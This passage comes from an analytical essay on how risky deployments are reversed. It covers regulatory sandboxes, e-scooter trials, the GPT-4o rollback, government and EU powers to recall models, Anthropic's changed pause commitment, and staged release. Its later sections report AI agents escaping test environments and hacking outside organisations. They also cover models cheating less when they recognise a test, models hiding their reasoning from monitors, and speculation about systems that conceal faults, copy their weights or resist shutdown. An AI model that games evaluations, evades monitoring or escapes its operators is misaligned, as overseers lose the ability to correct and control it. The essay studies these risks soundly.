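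Missouri also requires firms to file quarterly reports, which include any consumer complaints, and a final report on harm to consumers and any lawsuits. If a firm fails to file the final report, the state bars the firm and any company that later employs one of its leaders from the sandbox. The state can remove a firm at any time for breaking a rule that the state has not waived.

Under Singapore's 2016 rules, too, the relaxed requirements would expire by default at the end of a set period, as Conventus Law (2016) explained when the regulator proposed the rules. The rules for stopping a test earlier were less strict. Under the terms Didenko quotes, the discovery of a flaw ends a test if the risks outweigh the benefits and the firm acknowledges that it cannot fix the flaw in time. Conventus Law (2016) reports that the regulator added the comparison of risks and benefits in the final version.

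The comparison is reasonable, since almost every new product has some flaw. Requiring the firm's acknowledgement is harder to defend, because a firm that insists it can fix the problem could keep the test going. The regulator can still end a test when a firm breaks one of the conditions. Customers also have some protection, since they must acknowledge the risks before taking part and the firm must meet its obligations to them before it leaves, according to Bird & Bird's *Monetary Authority of Singapore issues FinTech regulatory sandbox guidelines*.

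### What happened to firms in the UK sandbox

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) received 146 applications for the first two cohorts of its regulatory sandbox and accepted 50. Of these, 41 had tested a product or were still testing one when the FCA published its report in October 2017. The other nine never started testing, some because they could not secure a partner they needed. In the first cohort, 75% of accepted firms completed their test, and about 90% of those, or roughly two-thirds of the firms accepted, were heading for a wider launch.

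One firm used its exit plan because too few customers wanted the product. This shows that an exit plan can work, but the case was easy because the firm had little revenue to lose, few customers had to move, and nobody had a reason to ask for more time. The FCA does not describe closing any test against a firm's wishes.

*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) covers the first five cohorts of the FCA's sandbox, for which 375 firms applied and 118 were accepted. In the two years after entering, firms raised 15% more capital than firms that entered later. Of the firms that entered, 75% were still operating, compared with 60% of similar firms that had never entered. The comparison with later entrants is useful because the FCA eventually accepted both groups. But as Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge, entry was not random, and the FCA may have picked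 firms with better prospects.

These results also measure success for the firms, not for their customers. A company can raise money and survive while selling a poor product. Cornelli and colleagues considered it too early to measure the effect on consumers. The FCA reported that every test had kept to its standard safeguards, but that does not show that no customer lost out.

The scheme has stayed small. It had accepted 195 firms since 2016 by the time of the FCA's 2025–26 work programme, according to FStech's *FCA Boosts Support For Innovative Firms In New Work Programme*. Applications rose from 52 in 2024/25 to 142 in 2025/26 (Financial Conduct Authority's *Theme 4*).

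### Utah's legal services sandbox

In August 2020 Utah's Supreme Court opened a sandbox for legal services. Participants could seek exemptions from the rule that reserves legal work for lawyers and the rule that stops non-lawyers from owning a share of a law firm. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) found that 105 organisations had applied by January 2024 and 51 held authorisations. Together they had provided 76,216 services.

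Clients had made 14 complaints. Nine were about harms monitored in the sandbox, such as a wrong legal result or an unnecessary purchase, a rate of one per 8,468 services. Cornett and colleagues also report one complaint of any kind per 4,011 services, but 14 complaints works out to one per 5,444.

The low rate is encouraging but hard to interpret. Clients may not realise that they received bad advice, and nobody collects comparable figures for ordinary lawyers. Only three audits took place, though none found substantial harm. Lawyers or their staff, sometimes using software, provided about four-fifths of the services, so the figures mostly describe fairly conventional legal work. The evaluators also have an interest in the result, because their institute, IAALS, published the model for Utah's sandbox.

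The sandbox did least to test its boldest idea, which was to allow services with little or no involvement from a lawyer. The court authorised only one organisation to provide them, and that organisation withdrew before launching any. Meanwhile, AI chatbots began giving legal advice directly to the public without the court's authorisation. A draft report for the Utah Supreme Court (August 2026) concludes that developments outside the sandbox were more informative about legal technology than those inside it.

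The court planned to run the sandbox for two years. In May 2021, after nine months, it extended the term to seven years to give the reforms more time to have an effect and researchers more time to assess that effect. The sandbox is now authorised until August 2027 (Utah State Bar's *Utah Legal Services Innovation Office*).

For most of that time, participants did not know what would happen to them at the end. Some told Cornett and colleagues that uncertainty about permanent licences had made firms hesitant to join. In May 2026 a committee of the Utah Supreme Court (2026) was still discussing what to do about the 19 or so organisations exempt from the ownership rule. It could let the old rule return, change the rule broadly or narrowly, or create a new permit system.

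Rasa Legal, which helps people clear their criminal records for $500 a case, had recently raised $5 million and told the committee it needed outside owners to afford software engineers. It also described other ways it could organise the business if the exemption ended, and it has since left the sandbox by choice. But the committee worried that if the court did nothing, firms might ask the state legislature for a more generous law, as some had in Colorado. The end of an exemption may therefore not be final, even if the court enforces it.

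### England's e-scooter trials

The UK government allowed trials of rental electric scooters in England in July 2020, and they were supposed to end in November 2021. The Department for Transport's *Rental e-scooter trials* (2025) lists five extensions and the reason for each.

| New end date | Reason the department gave |
| --- | --- |
| March 2022 | The pandemic had slowed the start, so it needed more time to gather evidence |
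| November 2022 | It had issued new safety guidance |
| May 2024 | It wanted to consider what further evidence would help |
| May 2026 | It wanted to build on what it had learned about safety, use and the environment, and to study travel after the pandemic |
| May 2028 | It wanted to fill gaps in the evidence before deciding how to legislate |

A trial planned for 16 months is now due to last 94. Each of the five reasons for extending it is plausible on its own, and the department has learned from the trials. It published a national evaluation in December 2022 and expected to finish a second in 2026. But in giving those reasons, the department never specified a finding that would settle whether to legalise the scooters permanently or ban them. Without one, another gap in the evidence can always justify a further extension.

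Local approvals can make renewal even easier. London's trial may continue "without further approval" until any later end date the government sets, according to the Greater London Authority's *MD3227 Delegation of mayoral powers*. This avoids repeating the paperwork, but it also means city officials don't have to decide whether to continue the trial when the government extends it.

Despite the extensions, operators also face prolonged uncertainty about the rules, Thorpe (2025) reports in *England extends e-scooter trials but operators face continued uncertainty*. They can keep running a service but cannot count on having one in a few years. The repeated extensions have also postponed a decision on privately owned e-scooters, which are still illegal to ride on public roads.

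The department can still undo the trial because the law continues to treat the scooters as motor vehicles, and ministers can revoke the special orders that allow particular models on the road. Stopping would be technically simple, so *f* is high, but *a*, the decision to act, is the weak step.

### Why expiry dates give way

In principle, expiry is one of the strongest triggers for reversal in any of these fields, because nobody has to find a fault, prove it or start a dispute. Anyone who wants to continue has to ask. Europe's yearly renewal of conditional drug approvals works the same way. A fixed date also protects against faults that nobody thought to look for.

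By the time a sandbox exemption is due to expire, more people usually depend on it than when officials set the date. Customers would lose a service they use. Some investors may have committed money before anyone knew the result of the test, since Cornelli and colleagues found that the boost to funding was strongest in the first six to twelve months after entry, and a test takes about six months. Officials also have reasons to renew the exemption. They would be blamed for the disruption if they closed a popular scheme and for later accidents if they made it permanent, and an extension avoids both for another year or two.

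Repeated renewals can also make a time limit less strict than it looks. A firm in Missouri would need five one-year extensions to reach the seven-year maximum. If the state granted 90% of requests, each decided independently, 59% of the firms that kept asking would reach it. If the state granted 98%, 90% of those firms would. The approval rate may well rise over time, because a firm asking for its fifth extension probably has more customers than when it asked for its first.

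Extending a trial can be reasonable. Closing the e-scooter trials in November 2021 would have wasted much of the evidence, since the pandemic had delayed them and changed how people travelled. An extension is easier to justify if the regulator states which question remains open, what answer would end the trial and when the evidence is due. The regulator also needs to keep the number of customers low enough that closing the trial remains practical. Otherwise, each extension makes it harder to refuse the next one.

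### Experiment or deregulation

Supporters argue that regulators often have to either ban a product they do not understand or let everyone sell it. A sandbox lets them see it in use first, and the firm gets help with safeguards while the product is still easy to change. About a third of the firms that tested in the FCA's first cohort substantially changed their business model before a wider launch, the stage at which Collingridge thought correction was easiest.

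Critics reply that the rules exist to protect people and that a sandbox lets favoured companies avoid them. In 2018 Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, said, "Toddlers play in sandboxes. Adults play by the rules." Selection for a sandbox can also look like official approval. A working group wrote in an interim report to the Utah Supreme Court (2026) that some firms from outside the state had exploited the relaxed rules to market themselves, often without showing a clear benefit to people in Utah. To limit this problem, Arizona forbids firms in its financial sandbox to use the results of official examinations in messages to customers.

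The strength of the criticism depends on what a sandbox relaxes. It is weak against the FCA's sandbox, which mostly grants small licences with conditions. For example, firms that wanted to sell their own insurance often could not meet the initial requirements for insurers, and the alternative was to act as intermediaries for an established insurer. The criticism is stronger against schemes that suspend consumer protections for years.

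A sandbox is still more cautious than changing a rule for everyone at once, as Arizona did in 2020 when it abolished its restriction on who may own a law firm (LawNext, *Five years after reform, Stanford study offers comprehensive look at legal innovation*, 2025). Utah's exemptions will end unless somebody acts, but Arizona would have to repeal its change if it proved harmful.

The way Utah's sandbox is ending may be the critics' best evidence from the state. In April 2026 the working group on law firm ownership agreed that there was not enough evidence that reform directly improves access to justice (Utah Supreme Court's *Rule 5.4 Meeting Minutes* (2026)). The group on legal technology still wants to let any software, including AI, provide legal services as long as it displays clear warnings. Utah would then be making a permanent exception for services that its sandbox never managed to test.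 That may still be sensible, since people already use chatbots for legal advice and a ban would be hard to enforce.

### Sandboxes for AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 originally gave every member state until 2 August 2026 to have at least one AI sandbox. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) reports that in August 2025 only Spain had one running, while 16 countries had announced no plans. The EU then moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to a law firm's guide, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

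The same reform creates an EU-level sandbox and allows more testing outside sandboxes, according to *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) by ACT, a trade group for app developers and other small technology firms. Under the original proposal, the EU's AI Office would run the new sandbox from 2028 (CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). The reform also postponed the main rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will give firms only four months to practise complying before those rules apply.

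Utah and Texas have AI sandboxes. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for exemptions from US federal regulations.

| Scheme | What it relaxes | How long it lasts | What happens at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU national sandboxes | No fines under the Act for firms that follow the agreed plan and official guidance in good faith | Set for each project; can be extended | The authority writes an exit report, and the product must meet the Act's rules before it goes on sale |
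| EU real-world testing outside a sandbox | Some high-risk systems can be tested before they fully comply | Up to six months, plus six more | Testing stops, and the product must comply before it goes on sale |
| Utah's AI office | State rules or penalties named in an agreement | Up to 12 months, plus one extension of 12 | The agreement ends and the ordinary rules apply |
| Texas | Certain state laws and licensing rules | Up to 36 months; can be extended for good cause | The ordinary rules apply |
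| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Federal regulations that an agency agrees to waive or modify | Two years, renewable up to a total of ten | The waived regulations apply again |

The EU's rules for testing outside a sandbox come closest to making a test fully reversible. The 2024 Act requires that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and the company must have a procedure for recalling the system promptly if it ends a test after a serious incident. Participants can withdraw at any time and ask for their personal data to be deleted. An expiry date covers only a test's legal status, but these conditions also cover its effects. They are hard to meet because some decisions can be reversed only for a limited time. For example, an employer can reconsider a rejected applicant only while the job is still open.

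Utah's AI office has been cautious. It has five staff, at least one of them trained in machine learning, and it consulted therapists before approving an AI therapy app. It took on only three participants between May 2024 and August 2026, according to the draft report to Utah's Supreme Court. The state's legal services sandbox authorised about 50 organisations with two full-time staff and a board of volunteers. The AI office's close supervision makes it more likely that someone will notice a fault, but three tests in over two years cover a tiny part of a fast-moving industry.

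The SANDBOX Act would allow much longer exemptions. A company would need four renewals to reach ten years, and officials could refuse each one. But by the later renewals, other businesses could have built services around the exempt product. Collingridge thought this kind of dependence makes a technology too costly to change.

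## Which of these methods carry over to AI

An AI developer can withdraw a model much more easily than a mining company can remove nuclear waste from a salt mine, as long as nobody else has a copy of the model. A model's behavior depends mainly on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers use the model over the internet can cut off access within hours. If the company has published the weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep running the model.

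The other fields' methods depend on conditions that AI only partly meets.

| Method | What it depends on | Whether AI has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical custody, as in a waste repository | Nobody else holding the material | Only while the weights stay secret |
| A preserved earlier version, as in software | An old version that still works with everything around it | Usually, for recent versions |
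| A gradual exit, as in plans for solar geoengineering | Time and a substitute | Yes, for most current uses |
| Agreed triggers, as in river management | A finding defined beforehand and someone bound to act on it | Rarely; developers mostly write their own and can change them |
| A confirmatory test, as for drugs | A definite use, a measurable outcome and the same behaviour in and out of the test | Less and less |
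| An expiry date, as in a sandbox | A default that survives users' objections | Only in some test schemes |

### Rolling back and retiring GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that caused it to flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Three days after the update, the company began restoring an earlier version.

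The rollback worked, but OpenAI had missed the fault before release. Its own tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. User approval served as a surrogate endpoint, and flattery can raise approval without helping anyone. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

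Withdrawing the whole model took much longer than reversing the update.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| 25 April 2025 | Released the flattering update |
| 28 April 2025 | Began restoring the earlier version |
| August 2025 | Removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced that it would retire GPT-4o |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

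OpenAI reversed the August removal because users protested. OpenAI (2026) explained that some users needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's style of conversation. By the time of the final retirement, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). TechRadar reported that some users were still angry, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate the model.

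The extra six months gave most users time to move. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o in its API, the service through which other companies' programs use its models, although VentureBeat reported that OpenAI would remove one text-only variant from the API in February 2026. A gradual exit is easier here than in solar geoengineering because another model can usually do the same work. Stopping solar geoengineering suddenly could cause a termination shock. Businesses can also prepare for a model's sudden withdrawal. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, advises developers to make models switchable by changing a setting, and project managers to rehearse using a second supplier.

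Retirement, unlike a rollback, normally moves people to a newer model. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o. A company that retires models this quickly has fewer proven models in service to fall back on. It can keep the old weights, but it needs computers to run them and may have to add defences against attacks discovered since.

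### Custody of the weights

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly a state can force a model off the market when one company holds it. Three days after the US developer Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered it to stop any foreign national from using them. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night to be sure of complying. Customers had to fall back on its other models.

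According to Fortune (2026), the Commerce Department had used its export control powers. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, but the government's letter gave no details. The company had seen a demonstration that found only a few minor, known security flaws, which other public models could also find. Stan (2026) reports in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic called the order disproportionate.

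Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger. Still, when an order includes no evidence, readers can't tell from it what would justify restoring access. By October, Anthropic was again describing Fable 5 as a general-release model. If the alarm was false, customers lost a working product needlessly, and the simple formula for an undo option leaves out that loss.

No government could have done this to a model with published weights. After the GPT-4o rollback, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said that nobody can roll back an open model. If 20 organisations hold copies and each has a 95% chance of deleting its copy when asked, the chance that all the copies disappear is 36%. With 100 organisations, it is 0.6%. Any remaining copy can be used to make more, whereas Stocamine's operator knew that each drum was in only one place.

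Secret model weights are easier to control than published ones, but a thief could still copy them. Cutting off customers does not stop the developer's own staff from using the model.

### The European power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to reverse the release of a general-purpose model. Under *Article 93* (AI Act Service Desk), the Commission can ask a developer to meet its obligations, to reduce a serious risk found by an official evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as keeping the product from reaching the market, and recall as having it returned, taken out of service or disabled after customers have received it.

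The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Cornelißen.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives the size of the unit that evaluates models. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases".

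*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into outside organisations' computers. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

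The Commission then asked for more information, including the number of incidents and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. By late November it had announced no restriction, withdrawal or recall. An open letter from campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the Commission to use all its powers if necessary, up to removing models from the market.

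Four months is a reasonable time to establish the facts before removing a product. But no finding obliges the Commission to act, so the power to recall resembles the sand trigger at Glen Canyon, which leads only to a discussion. The power may also not cover testing, which is when these incidents happened. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the Act's research exemption excludes testing from its rules. If they are right, a developer could keep testing a model after a recall had stopped European customers from using it.

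### Anthropic's pause commitment

Developers have also set triggers for themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which specified levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The existing models would have served as the fallback.

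Anthropic released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 24 February 2026, without the unilateral commitment to pause. The company had hoped that the industry would agree on the risks, but it had not. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reported that the company also cited stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. The policy includes a safety roadmap, risk reports, outside review and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

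The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by AI companies worthless.

Anthropic's argument can be tested on the earlier example of a deployment that loses 200 when it goes wrong. An undo option with a 34% chance of working was worth about +13. If there is an 80% chance that a rival will cause the same loss anyway, the option prevents the loss only a fifth as often. Its value falls to −1.4 because the expected loss it prevents is now smaller than its upkeep. If the chance is 50%, the option is still worth +4.1. The argument for dropping the pledge therefore depends on how closely rivals are following and whether a pause would influence them. An agreement that bound several developers would avoid much of the problem.

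This was a lapse in that the rules changed, but Anthropic changed them deliberately and publicly. It publishes each new version and marks the changes. Semafor quotes a board member who defended the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But competition was predictable in 2023, and a commitment to pause is most useful when a company has strong reasons not to pause. Loosening the limits on permanent storage at Stocamine took an act of parliament, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its policy itself. Anthropic had issued three more versions by 26 May 2026.

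The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, did pause some of its own work that summer. In July it was testing whether Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

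The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) stopped its riskiest hacking tests and said that before resuming it would tighten control of internet access, monitor tests live and review how it designs them. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had made these changes by 1 October and could resume most of the work. Stating the conditions beforehand made it easier to check whether the pause had achieved anything. The institute also had less to lose from pausing than a company would, because it does not sell the models it tests.

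### A cycle of correction before release

A proposal by Anthropic's alignment researchers comes close to adaptive management. Developers would look in several ways for signs that an AI system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims they did not intend, and quickly identify the likely cause. They would then rewind the later stages of training as far as necessary and try again. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans. They would continue monitoring after release, which could start another cycle.

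Rewinding works well for AI because the developer can save the weights at each stage and return to them exactly, which no river manager can do. But when a new attempt passes the tests, the developer can't easily tell whether the fault is gone or only hidden. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of removing the fault, a 10% chance of hiding it from the tests and a 40% chance of leaving it visible. Developers who retry until a model passes will almost always get one, but one in six of those models will still have the fault. They can lower that share by holding some tests back until the end.

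### What would count as a confirmatory trial

Andrew Tutt, an American lawyer, proposed in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) that a federal agency keep certain algorithms off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, applied lessons from the FDA to general-purpose models in *Safe before sale* (2023). The institute wanted regulators to evaluate these models throughout their life cycle and developers to bear the burden of proof.

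A drug trial tests one product for one illness, but people use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks. A regulator could approve a model for particular uses, as the FDA approves a drug for particular indications. For example, a hospital group might let half its wards use a new model to draft discharge letters while the others kept the old one. After six months, independent reviewers would compare medication errors. A high score on a medical exam would be only a surrogate for that outcome. The comparison would count as a confirmatory trial if, before it started, the group had chosen the outcome to measure and the result that would end the new model's use.

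Testing for rare failures requires many more cases. To show with 95% confidence that a model takes a seriously harmful action in fewer than one task in 100,000, reviewers would need to see about 300,000 tasks without one. Developers can examine records on this scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million records for signs that models had reached the internet, after which its model Claude reviewed 9.2 million in more detail. But Anthropic ran the scan because an earlier search had missed a break-in from January 2026, which the company found only in August.

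Another difficulty is that models change quickly. GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year (Willison, 2025), and Anthropic followed Fable 5 with Fable 5.2 after five months. Cancer drugs have typically taken about three years to move from accelerated to full approval. By the time a trial that long ended, the model it tested would usually no longer be on sale. Regulators could ask for a shorter comparison after each major update, but this would miss harm that takes years to appear.

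An expiry date would at least force a decision about whether to renew permission for a risky use. Like Europe's conditional drug approvals, that permission could end after a year unless the developer had reported the trial's results. AI sandboxes already set time limits on some tests. Outside them, an expiry date would work only if customers could return to an older model or do without one. If the only alternative were a newer model with even less evidence behind it, expiry would increase the risk it was meant to limit.

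### When a model recognises the test

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a tumour grows the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. In 96% of cases in UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) also found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. This removes evidence that monitors have relied on.

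A model may suspect it is being tested without changing what it does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried to measure the effect of this suspicion using a task built to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

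If the result held more widely, it would seriously distort a confirmatory trial, and enlarging the trial would not correct the error. Suppose a model misbehaves in 34% of ordinary runs but only 7% of those it treats as possible tests. If it treated half of the trial runs as possible tests, the measured rate would be 20.5%, and if it treated 96% of them that way, the rate would be 8.1%.

Developers could report this gap. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice it made. The figure for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

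Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the UK AISI incident and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to believe it is in a simulation. Good behaviour in a test deserves less confidence, since the model might have behaved well only because it expected someone to be watching.

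### Harm that remains after a withdrawal

A flaw in a popular model reaches many people at once, and the model's outputs remain after the developer withdraws it. OpenAI's rollback could not undo any impulsive decision someone had made in the previous three days. If a withdrawn model has written code for a bank, the bank must still find and check that code. Another developer may also have trained a new model on the old one's answers and passed on some of its behaviour, which recalling the original would not remove.

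Drug companies and electricity buyers have resisted reversals, and accidents or neglect may block them, but a drug, a dam or buried waste cannot itself resist. A sufficiently capable AI system might hide its faults in tests, copy its weights to another computer or persuade people to keep it running. GPT-4o's users defended it, though the model had not planned for them to do so. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence that agents can get out of a test environment than that they would try to avoid being shut down. But the two require overlapping skills, and the chance that an undoing works (*f*) would fall if a system used those skills against its operators.

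### The dispute over the first critical try

*Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?* restates a claim from an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky argues that people must align AI correctly the first time it operates at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a failure then would kill everyone and leave nobody to try again. The critical try is the first one in which a misaligned system could defeat every attempt to stop it. Developers may still build earlier models and learn from them.

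People who expect staged use to work reply that developers will have had many tries with weaker systems before they build a dangerous one. A weaker misaligned system would make mistakes, and its developers would switch it off and learn from them. Developers could also release each new model to a few users first, limit its powers and keep the previous model ready to replace it. If abilities grow gradually, the last safe system may be similar enough to the first dangerous one for the lessons to apply.

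Those who worry about the critical try doubt that the lessons would carry over. A weak system has little opportunity to take control, so its good behaviour may show only that it could not have succeeded. A system that understands its position might also behave well until it could take control. That first chance would be a new situation, and complicated software seldom works the first time in one.

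The disagreement is largely about whether the fatal fault would appear earlier in a milder form. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer's methods have such a fault, and that 100 releases of weaker systems produce no warning signs.

| Chance that the fault gives a warning in each release | Chance that the fault exists after 100 releases without one |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 27% |
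| 0% | 50% |

A long run of successes is very reassuring when the fault would often give a warning, but it provides no evidence about a fault that would stay hidden until the system was powerful enough.

Past cases support both sides. Managers at Glen Canyon learned from a badly timed first flood, and people also survived and corrected the failures behind OpenAI's rollback and the UK AISI's pause. But the faults at CrowdStrike and Microsoft stayed hidden through earlier successes because the conditions that exposed them had not yet arisen.

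AI has produced plenty of warning signs so far, which is some reason to expect more. Mythos 5 broke the limits of its test in about a fifth of runs, while its evaluators could still stop it. But these are only the faults that people noticed. Fable 5.2's lower rate of cheating in a labelled test suggests that newer models may show evaluators fewer faults, which a developer could mistake for progress.

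Developers also have to learn from faults quickly enough to keep up with development. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 between the January break-in and its discovery in August, so the company could not have used the break-in to improve either model before release. Even if every fault eventually produces a warning, developers need time to find the cause and test a correction before they build a system they could not stop.

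Staged release is therefore worthwhile even if the pessimists are right about the critical try, because it removes faults that would otherwise add to the danger. Success at one stage is weak evidence that a later system will be safe, and weaker still if that system can tell when it is being tested. In practice, it is hard to know when to stop relying on reversal. Parker and Irvine could estimate how much artificial cooling an operator could end abruptly, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how capable a model can become before its developers can no longer count on switching it off.
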